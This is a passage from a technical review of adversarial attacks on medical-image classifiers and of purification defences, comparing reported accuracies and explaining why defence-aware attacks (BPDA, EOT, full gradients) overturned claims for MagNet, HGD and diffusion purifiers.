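One study tested its defence on chest X-rays (normal, viral pneumonia or COVID-19) and on small skin images with seven diagnoses, at ε = 8/255. On the X-rays, a 100-step PGD attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.4% to 0.0%. Voting raised accuracy under attack to 89.6%, recovering 95% of the loss, but lowered accuracy without an attack by about three points, to 91.2%. Each X-ray took 3.8 seconds to process. With 100 copies, the time fell to 0.1 seconds, and accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack fell only from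 93.2% to 92.2%.

The size of the majority also helps identify misdiagnoses. With a ResNet-50 under PGD, the system misdiagnosed 8.6% of the X-rays. A threshold on the winning margin flagged most of these (7.8% of all X-rays) for a doctor to check, along with only 1.2% that were diagnosed correctly.

Some of the results suggest that the attack was not aimed at the whole system, since an attack computed against the complete defence should not raise its accuracy. In one setting with more noise, accuracy on X-rays rose from 77.4% without an attack to 89.4% at ε = 16/255. On skin images, a ResNet-50 with voting scored 68.7% without an attack and 78.5% under seven-step PGD.

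The median filter alone left the ResNet-18 at 0.0% on X-rays. Adding noise before the filter raised this to 89.6%, even though the filter then removes most of the noise. This may be because the attacker accounted for the filter in the first test but not for the noise and voting in the second. Xu and colleagues call all these attacks white-box but do not describe how they computed gradients through the vote.

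For comparison, they tested ComDefend, in which one network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. The recovery figures of 56 to 67% for chest X-rays come from this method, the closest in their study to an autoencoder purifier.

### The four accuracies side by side

The table uses PGD results when a study reports several attacks separately, and gives ε on a 0-to-1 scale. The last column is accuracy on unattacked images with the defence in place.

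| Study and images | Classifier | Defence | Attack and ε | What the attacker knew | Clean | Attacked | Purified | Unattacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim and Jo, four types | – | Siamese denoising autoencoder | Six attacks, ε – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, several sets | – | GAN | "Standard attacks", ε – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tsai and colleagues, four types | – | Denoising autoencoder | One pixel | – | – | – | – | – |
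| Alfarizy, chest X-ray | Xception | Autoencoder, attention, feature denoising | Five attacks, ε – | – | – | 0–62.66% | 91.18–93.58% | – |
| Alfarizy, retina | Xception | Same | Five attacks, ε – | – | – | 0–83.89% | 91.57–97.28% | – |
| Kansal and colleagues, chest X-ray | VGG-19 | HGD, logit loss | FGSM and PGD, 0.003–0.031 | Classifier | 91% | 8% | 82% | – |
| Kansal and colleagues, chest X-ray | COVID-Net | Same | Same | Neither classifier nor purifier | 87% | 64% | 33% | – |
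| Abd El-Aziz and colleagues, lung | Small network | Retrained from encoder | PGD, 0.005 | Probably the old classifier | 90% | 40% | 83% | 91% |
| Abd El-Aziz and colleagues, leukaemia | Small network | Same | PGD, 0.005 | Same | 86% | 47% | 87% | 90% |
| Abd El-Aziz and colleagues, brain | Small network | Same | PGD, 0.005 | Same | 95% | 77% | 93% | 96% |
| Xu and colleagues, chest X-ray | ResNet-18 | ComDefend | PGD, 0.031 | Classifier; defence unclear | 94.4% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
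| Xu and colleagues, chest X-ray | ResNet-50 | ComDefend | PGD, 0.031 | Same | 92.6% | 0.0% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, chest X-ray | ResNet-18 | Voting | PGD, 0.031 | Same | 94.4% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 91.2% |

The first three rows contain no accuracies. The dashes in those rows and in Alfarizy's mean that the abstracts don't report the figures. Alfarizy's rows lack clean accuracy, so the exact recovery fraction can't be calculated. Neither Alfarizy's rows nor Kansal and colleagues' include accuracy on unattacked images with the defence in place, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost through reconstruction itself. Only Abd El-Aziz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have all four cells filled. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues retrained the classifier, so Xu and colleagues' ComDefend results are the only complete measurement of compressing an image, rebuilding it and passing it to the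 original network.

### Compression, smoothing and adversarial training

Xu and colleagues compared seven ways of handling the same chest X-rays. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and MART treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Defence | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, PGD |
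|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 66.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| ComDefend | 88.3% | 63.2% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 61.4% |
| TRADES | 87.6% | 71.4% | 87.8% | 71.6% |
| MART | 94.0% | 74.6% | 89.2% | 74.0% |
| Voting | 91.2% | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.2% |

(Xu and colleagues' own comparison lists 95.6% for voting on unattacked images with ResNet-18, but their detailed results give that figure for a different filter.)

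ComDefend, which rebuilds the image, did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on attacked images and clearly worse on clean ones. The real gap under attack may be larger, because a white-box attack on an adversarially trained classifier targets the whole defence, whereas the perturbations used against ComDefend may have been computed without it. ComDefend has the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. It was also somewhat quicker to train, taking 1.3 hours compared with 1.5 for the ResNet-18.

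Abd El-Aziz and colleagues found the opposite order, with adversarial training 2 to 19 points behind their method. But they describe adding one fixed set of attacked images to the training data. A stronger version of adversarial training computes new attacks as the network changes, so the network cannot simply learn to recognise old ones. Separately, *Robustness of SEViT and MedViTV2 models under MI-FGSM attacks* (Akinci Hazir and Ayas, 2025) reports 81.33% accuracy for SEViT, an adversarially trained medical network, under an iterated form of FGSM.

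Diffusion purification has also outperformed simpler baselines. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports 75% accuracy with diffusion, 57% with the better of two baselines and 6% without a defence on a balanced two-class task at ε = 2/255.

Total-variation smoothing needs no training at all. It looks for an image z that stays close to the attacked image x′ but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels i and j:

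minimise ‖z − x′‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ − zⱼ|

On a flat background, this lowers the contrast of an isolated square w pixels wide by 2λ/w. A perturbation of 8/255 that alternates from pixel to pixel disappears at λ = 0.016. At that setting, the contrast of a one-pixel calcification would fall only from 0.30 to 0.27, leaving far more than simple averaging would. But removing a perturbation that forms patches 6 pixels wide requires λ = 0.094. This reduces the calcification's contrast to 0.11 and also erases a faint opacity 6 pixels wide with a contrast of 0.03.

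Kumar and Roopalakshmi (2026), in *Safeguarding Medical Images from Adversarial Intrusions Using Deep Learning*, applied this smoothing to pneumonia X-rays. They report better accuracy under FGSM and strong performance on clean images, but their abstract gives no numbers and mentions no stronger attack.

JPEG compression also needs no training. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. This can remove part of a perturbation, but it may also degrade calcifications, which consist largely of fine patterns. Some developers combine JPEG with adversarial training on lung images, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. A test from August 2026 compares JPEG, smoothing and adversarial training.

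### Why the reported recoveries differ so much

The fewer diagnoses a classifier has to choose from, the more accuracy it can recover by guessing. Suppose an attack takes a classifier from 90% accuracy to 0%, and the purified images are so poor that its answers are random. The recovery fraction would still be 56% with two equally common diagnoses, 37% with three and 16% with seven.

Uneven classes make this worse. Xu and colleagues took their skin images from the same collection as Xue and colleagues, and 6,705 of its 10,015 images show ordinary moles. A program that answered "mole" every time would score about 67%. Under 100-step PGD, no defence in Xu and colleagues' comparison scored more than 67.2% on these images. ComDefend with a ResNet-18 reached 55.2%, an apparent recovery of 74%, but always answering "mole" would have been more accurate. TRADES with a ResNet-50 scored 66.9% without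 an attack and 66.7 to 66.8% under every attack, so it may have been answering "mole" almost every time. Sensitivity for melanoma would show whether any of these defences was useful.

**Attack strength** can change the result even at the same ε. When Xu and colleagues put only a median filter in front of the ResNet-18 on skin images, accuracy was 38.2% under PGD with 7 steps, 15.1% with 20 and 4.0% with 100, and the recovery fraction fell from 51% to 5%. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues used PGD with three steps, which did less damage than FGSM to the lung and brain classifiers, a sign of a poorly tuned attack. It lowered the brain classifier's accuracy by only 18 points, so regaining 16 of them counts as 89% recovery.

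**Training on the test attack** helps a purifier learn patterns that other attacks might not leave. Kansal and colleagues trained on FGSM and PGD images and tested on the same two attacks, as did Abd El-Aziz and colleagues. Ashraf and colleagues, whose average recovery was about 18%, apparently trained their autoencoder only to copy clean X-rays. Shim and Jo say they trained theirs to remove noise. If that noise was random, the autoencoder wasn't trained on any of the six attacks in their test, which would make the test considerably harder.

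Retraining the classifier changes what the experiment measures. Alfarizy and Abd El-Aziz and colleagues both report accuracies close to or above 90% for systems whose classifier had changed. Those results may help someone build a new diagnostic model, but they do not predict how well an autoencoder would protect a classifier that a hospital has already bought. *Adversarial robustness enhancement in deep learning* (2025) reports 79% accuracy against attacks on a breast-imaging system after adaptive denoising. The same uncertainty applies there because the denoising was part of a method that strengthens the network layer by layer.

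Recovery also depends on the type of image. *Secure yet fragile* describes tests of CLIPure, which cleans the code that a vision-language model computes from an image rather than the image itself. Recovery was strongest on images of organs and weakest on images of tissue, where the diagnosis depends on fine cellular detail. Under strong iterated attacks, the tissue classifiers regained only a modest amount of accuracy.

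## Does the defence hold when the attacker knows about it?

Most purifiers tested against attackers who know about them have failed, or kept only part of their apparent benefit. An attacker who has both the purifier and the classifier can treat them as one network and run FGSM or PGD on the pair. Such attacks have reduced classification accuracy to zero for several purifiers used on photographs. Diffusion purifiers have resisted better, but the classifier still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong. There is little evidence either way for medical images.

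### One gradient for the whole system

If P is the purifier and f the classifier, the system computes f(P(x)). The gradient of its loss with respect to the original pixels follows from the chain rule:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient with respect to the pixels of the purified image. The table J lists how much each purified pixel changes when each input pixel changes, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. Training an autoencoder requires the same kind of calculation, so standard software does it automatically. FGSM and PGD then use the sign of the resulting gradient as before.

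In the earlier two-pixel example, the purifier replaces each pixel with the average of the two. Suppose the classifier's score is the first pixel minus 0.2 times the second, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to raise the score.

| Situation | Change to the pixels | Change after purification | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | (0.1, −0.1) | – | 0.12 |
| Purifier, defence-unaware attack | (0.1, −0.1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
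| Purifier, defence-aware attack | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.08 |

With the purifier in place, the score is 0.8 times the average of the two pixels, or 0.4 times their sum. Brightening either pixel raises the score, so FGSM now brightens both. Purification removes only a third of the attack's effect, whereas it appeared to remove all of it in the defence-unaware test. The earlier classifier, with weights of 3 and −1, is no longer fully protected either. Brightening both pixels raises its score by 0.2, half the rise that FGSM causes without a purifier.

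A reconstruction method that limits error can still leave the classifier open to attack, because a small error can be enough to fool it. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, rebuilt handwritten digits from incomplete measurements and passed them to a classifier. One of their methods, total-variation minimisation, guarantees under suitable conditions that the error in the rebuilt image is at most a fixed multiple of the disturbance in the measurements. When they attacked reconstruction and classifier together, accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations but fell to zero for larger ones with every method, including total-variation minimisation. The rebuilt digits they show were still recognisable.

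### The defeats of MagNet and HGD

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet would withstand an attacker who knew the classifier's weights but not those of the autoencoders. MagNet also chose its reformer at random from several, so that an attacker could not learn which one it would use. Carlini and Wagner got around both precautions in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

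The attackers trained 32 autoencoders and searched for small perturbations that fooled the classifier after the images passed through them, without setting off the detectors. They then tested the images on a separate MagNet with 16 different autoencoders. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen for 99% of the digits and 100% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

*MagNet* made the attack somewhat harder. Carlini and Wagner measured each perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The average length needed for a successful attack rose by 37% on digits (from 1.64 to 2.25) and by 50% on photographs (from 0.30 to 0.45).

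APE-GAN, a similar purifier trained as a GAN, also failed on every image when the attacker knew about it. The purified images were further from the originals (a distance of 5.8) than the attacked images were (4.3), so the purifier was enlarging the perturbation instead of removing it.

Breaking HGD took even less effort. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, using Liao and colleagues' published code. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at ε = 4/255, and the attack could produce any wrong answer they chose. Liao and colleagues had reported about 75% accuracy at the same ε against attacks that didn't account for the defence.

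Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks did not account for the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such attacks is not useful, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had defined this category of attack only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker.

### Purifiers that hide the gradient or act at random

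PGD can also fail because its gradient is wrong. If a purifier rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels, a very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier is not much safer, because a larger change can still cross a rounding boundary and reach it.

Evaluators deal with this by using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which they run the real purifier to get the diagnosis but substitute a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the purified image as equal to the input, which is reasonable because a purifier should change the image only slightly.

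A random purifier gives a different gradient on each run, so evaluators run it many times and average the gradients, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Suppose one pixel's gradient follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is ten times its mean. A single run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%. An attack that uses one run per step may therefore fail even though the system is easy to fool.

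Attacks on random defences also need a stricter definition of success. Athalye and Carlini defeated Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in nine out of ten runs, and their attack succeeded on 97% of images.

### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

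Diffusion purifiers are randomised and can take dozens of steps or more. Computing the exact gradient means storing the intermediate results of every step, which often requires more memory than researchers have. Early evaluations therefore relied on shortcuts. The DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which works backwards to calculate the gradient without storing all those results but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Other evaluations used BPDA.

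Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient directly when memory allowed. Otherwise, they computed it through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. ADP and GDMP are diffusion purifiers or close relatives, and DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion.

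| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

With the adjoint method, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38%. Accuracy also depended on the type of attack. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients, although researchers usually regard AutoAttack as the harder test.

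Better gradients also reversed the result for SODEF, another defence without diffusion. Under AutoAttack, the underlying classifier had an accuracy of 53.69% on its own. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when Lee and Kim used the adjoint method, but accuracy was only 49.28% when they used the full gradient, so the defence made the system easier to attack.

Strong evaluation takes a lot of computation. In their experiments on purifier settings, Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradient calculations per image. *ADBM* (2024) describes this kind of computation as worthwhile to avoid a false sense of security. It reports 41 to 46% accuracy for DiffPure under an attack with full gradients and many random draws, depending on how the purifier removes the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the early gains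 from diffusion purification as overestimated and lists randomness as a reason to suspect hidden gradients.

Newer designs add more noise. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) correct the image as they denoise it, to keep it close to the original despite the extra noise. They report a record 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best. Their method takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier purifier by Lee and colleagues.

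The purifier's own developers reported that result using AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found too weak a test for diffusion purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues say their method does not rely on hidden gradients, but they conjecture that the added noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which is a reason for others to test it with different gradient methods. Even if the figure holds, the classifier misclassifies more than half of the attacked photographs.

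### An autoencoder tested end to end

Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun (2026), in *ADS Guard*, published one of the few recent defence-aware tests of an autoencoder purifier. Their data are not images but readings such as temperature, light and carbon dioxide, from which classifiers judge whether a room is occupied. The encoder compresses 20 successive readings from all the sensors into a code of 32 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds them. The training loss is

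L = reconstruction error + 0.01 × ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²

where E is the encoder and x′ an FGSM-attacked version of x. The second term encourages the encoder to give both versions the same code. Chaudhari and colleagues trained one purifier per dataset and placed it in front of five kinds of classifier without retraining them.

The hardest dataset, Building59, has three levels of occupancy. The table gives accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.2 standard deviations of each sensor's readings.

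| Classifier | No attack | PGD, no purifier | PGD ignoring the purifier | PGD allowing for the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 65.0% | 37.1% | 51.7% | 38.5% |
| GRU | 64.8% | 39.4% | 48.8% | 34.1% |
| 1D-CNN | 57.8% | 35.6% | 46.0% | 35.2% |
| MLP | 62.3% | 25.2% | 55.8% | 37.2% |
| Transformer | 68.3% | 35.0% | 47.9% | 35.3% |

On average, the purifier raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points when the attacker ignored it and by 1.6 points when the attacker accounted for it. Only the MLP kept a substantial gain. The GRU did worse with the purifier than without it.

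The other two datasets have only two classes, occupied and empty. On the UCI dataset, the purifier still raised average accuracy by about 9 points under the defence-aware attack, compared with 12 under the ordinary one. On the Room Occupancy dataset, the average gain fell from about 7 points to less than half a point. All five classifiers scored between 87.6% and 89.7% there. Chaudhari and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that only about 7% of the test examples came from occupied rooms, so a program that always answered "empty" would have scored higher, at 93%.

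They conclude that the purifier remains effective under the stronger attacks. That conclusion is fair for the UCI data, but the other two sets of results barely support it.

### Signs of a falsely strong result

In 4 of the 30 comparisons in *ADS Guard*, accuracy was higher under the defence-aware attack than under the ordinary one. For example, the GRU's accuracy on the UCI data was 82.46% under defence-aware FGSM and 79.04% under ordinary FGSM. An attacker who knows about the purifier can always ignore it, so accuracy should never be higher under the defence-aware attack. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute these cases to the difficulty of the optimisation and warn against reading them as extra robustness.

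An attacker with full access should do at least as much damage as one without it. If a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is probably using a poor gradient.

A large difference in accuracy between gradient methods is another warning. DiffPure's accuracy ranged from 81% to 47% depending on how Lee and Kim computed the gradient, and only the lowest figure is much use as a measure of security. If accuracy is still falling when researchers double the number of random draws, the attack has not reached its full strength.

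Some of the apparent robustness may also come from the rounding of pixel values when images are saved. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rounding attacked ImageNet photographs to whole grey levels made about 38% of the attacks fail. If a purifier were tested on rounded images, these failures would be attributed to it unless the researchers also tested rounding alone.

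### What the medical studies tested

None of the medical purifier studies covered here clearly reports a defence-aware attack. Kansal and colleagues, Ashraf and colleagues, and Abd El-Aziz and colleagues apparently attacked a classifier without its defence. The others relied mostly on transfer attacks or did not make clear whether the attack took the defence into account.

The accuracy recovered in published medical studies is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Kansal and colleagues, for example, reached 82% on COVID-19 X-rays with HGD, the design whose accuracy fell to 0% on photographs once the attack included the denoiser. The drop might be smaller on X-rays, but their result is no evidence of that, because their attack did not account for the denoiser.

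Researchers have already tested detectors of adversarial medical images this way. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) added a term to the attack that keeps the classifier's internal features within the range typical of clean images. They report that the modified attack evaded several leading detectors on three medical datasets. They also found that internal features were easier to shift for medical images than for natural ones, which makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

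### When the attacker cannot get the purifier

A hospital might reply that nobody outside it has the purifier's weights. Genzel and colleagues go further, noting that medical imaging typically has no adversary, and consider random disturbances the more practical concern. But if a particular hospital faces no adversary, it has little reason to accept the degradation caused by a purifier's reconstruction.

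Secrecy does help against an attacker. On photographs, Kim and colleagues' autoencoder did much better against transfer attacks than against defence-aware attacks, and Bortsova and colleagues' transfer attacks weakened when the surrogate was trained on different images from the target classifier. An attacker with no access to the classifier and little suitable data may well fail.

The defeat of *MagNet* shows the limits of this protection when the attacker has the classifier. Carlini and Wagner used their own copies of the defender's autoencoders. These were good enough because autoencoders trained on similar images learn to preserve similar patterns. In the two-pixel example, any good autoencoder trained on images with two equal pixels will preserve changes in overall brightness. The attacker therefore needs only the same kind of images, which large public collections provide for X-rays.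 Replacing a leaked purifier with a newly trained one would not help much if the new one preserves the same patterns.

The weights may not stay secret. A company that sells one purifier to hundreds of hospitals has to protect every copy, and if a hospital uses a published model, attackers can download it too. An insider may have direct access. An attacker who can submit many images and see the scores doesn't need the weights, because they can use the scores to estimate the gradient of the whole system, including the purifier.

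Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences that depend on secrecy by computing the attack on a separately trained copy of the defence. Training a second autoencoder takes little compute, and this test is much more realistic than an attack on the undefended classifier.

### X-rays altered by an image generator

FGSM and PGD leave patterns that rarely occur in real images, which gives a purifier something to remove. Pal and colleagues developed an attack on chest X-rays that produces more natural-looking changes. It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, and works as follows:

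1. The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns the X-ray into a code, and the attack adds noise to it.
2. A network estimates the original code from the noisy one, guided by the phrase "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with an adjustable meaning.
3. The decoder turns the estimated code back into an X-ray, which goes to the diagnostic classifier.
4. The attack follows the gradient back through the classifier and image generator, but adjusts only the network that encodes the phrase. It repeats this to make the diagnosis wrong while keeping the image similar to the original.

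The table gives the AUROC of three classifiers on two tasks, detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and identifying 15 chest conditions at once.

| Task and attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, no attack | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Atelectasis, FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Atelectasis, PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Atelectasis, Carlini and Wagner's method | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
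| Atelectasis, diffusion attack | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 15 conditions, no attack | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 15 conditions, FGSM | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 15 conditions, PGD | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 conditions, Carlini and Wagner's method | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 15 conditions, diffusion attack | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column and also changed the images least. Its images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM. But PGD can probably do more damage than this comparison shows. A strong white-box PGD attack can push AUROC close to 0, while the PGD attack here barely affected two of the atelectasis classifiers and did slightly less damage to them than FGSM.

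Pal and colleagues also tried simple defences. The undefended figures in this table match those for EfficientNet on the 15-condition task, where its AUROC was 0.80 without an attack. The percentages for adversarial training are the share of images that were attacked.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's method | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
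| Gaussian smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Against the diffusion attack, smoothing restored about 4% of the lost AUROC, JPEG compression 6% and the stronger adversarial training 26%. The best result, an AUROC of 0.536, is only slightly better than guessing.

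A clinician compared readings of the original and altered X-rays to check whether the attack had changed the visible disease. The interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. In the other 26.2% of multi-disease images, the attack may have changed the signs of disease. If so, a different answer from the classifier is not clearly a mistake. Only one clinician took part, and Pal and colleagues call for several radiologists and a measure of their agreement. It would also help to know how often a reader's interpretation of an unaltered X-ray changes on a second reading.

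Pal and colleagues did not test an autoencoder as a defence, but one would probably struggle against their attack. A purifier removes what does not fit the images it has learned, and these X-rays come from a decoder that was also trained to produce realistic images. The attack resembles the change of (0.1, 0.1) in the two-pixel example, which leaves an ordinary image with nothing for the purifier to correct. However, a purifier trained only on X-rays may preserve different patterns from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so it could still disrupt some of the attack.

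Dai and colleagues report that existing purifiers do poorly against attacks made with image generators. They argue that these attack images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so disturbing their fine detail can restore the right answer. Their defence blurs the image and then sharpens it with a diffusion model. They report better results than earlier purifiers against both generated and ordinary attacks, but they tested on everyday photographs, which can usually lose more fine detail than X-rays can.
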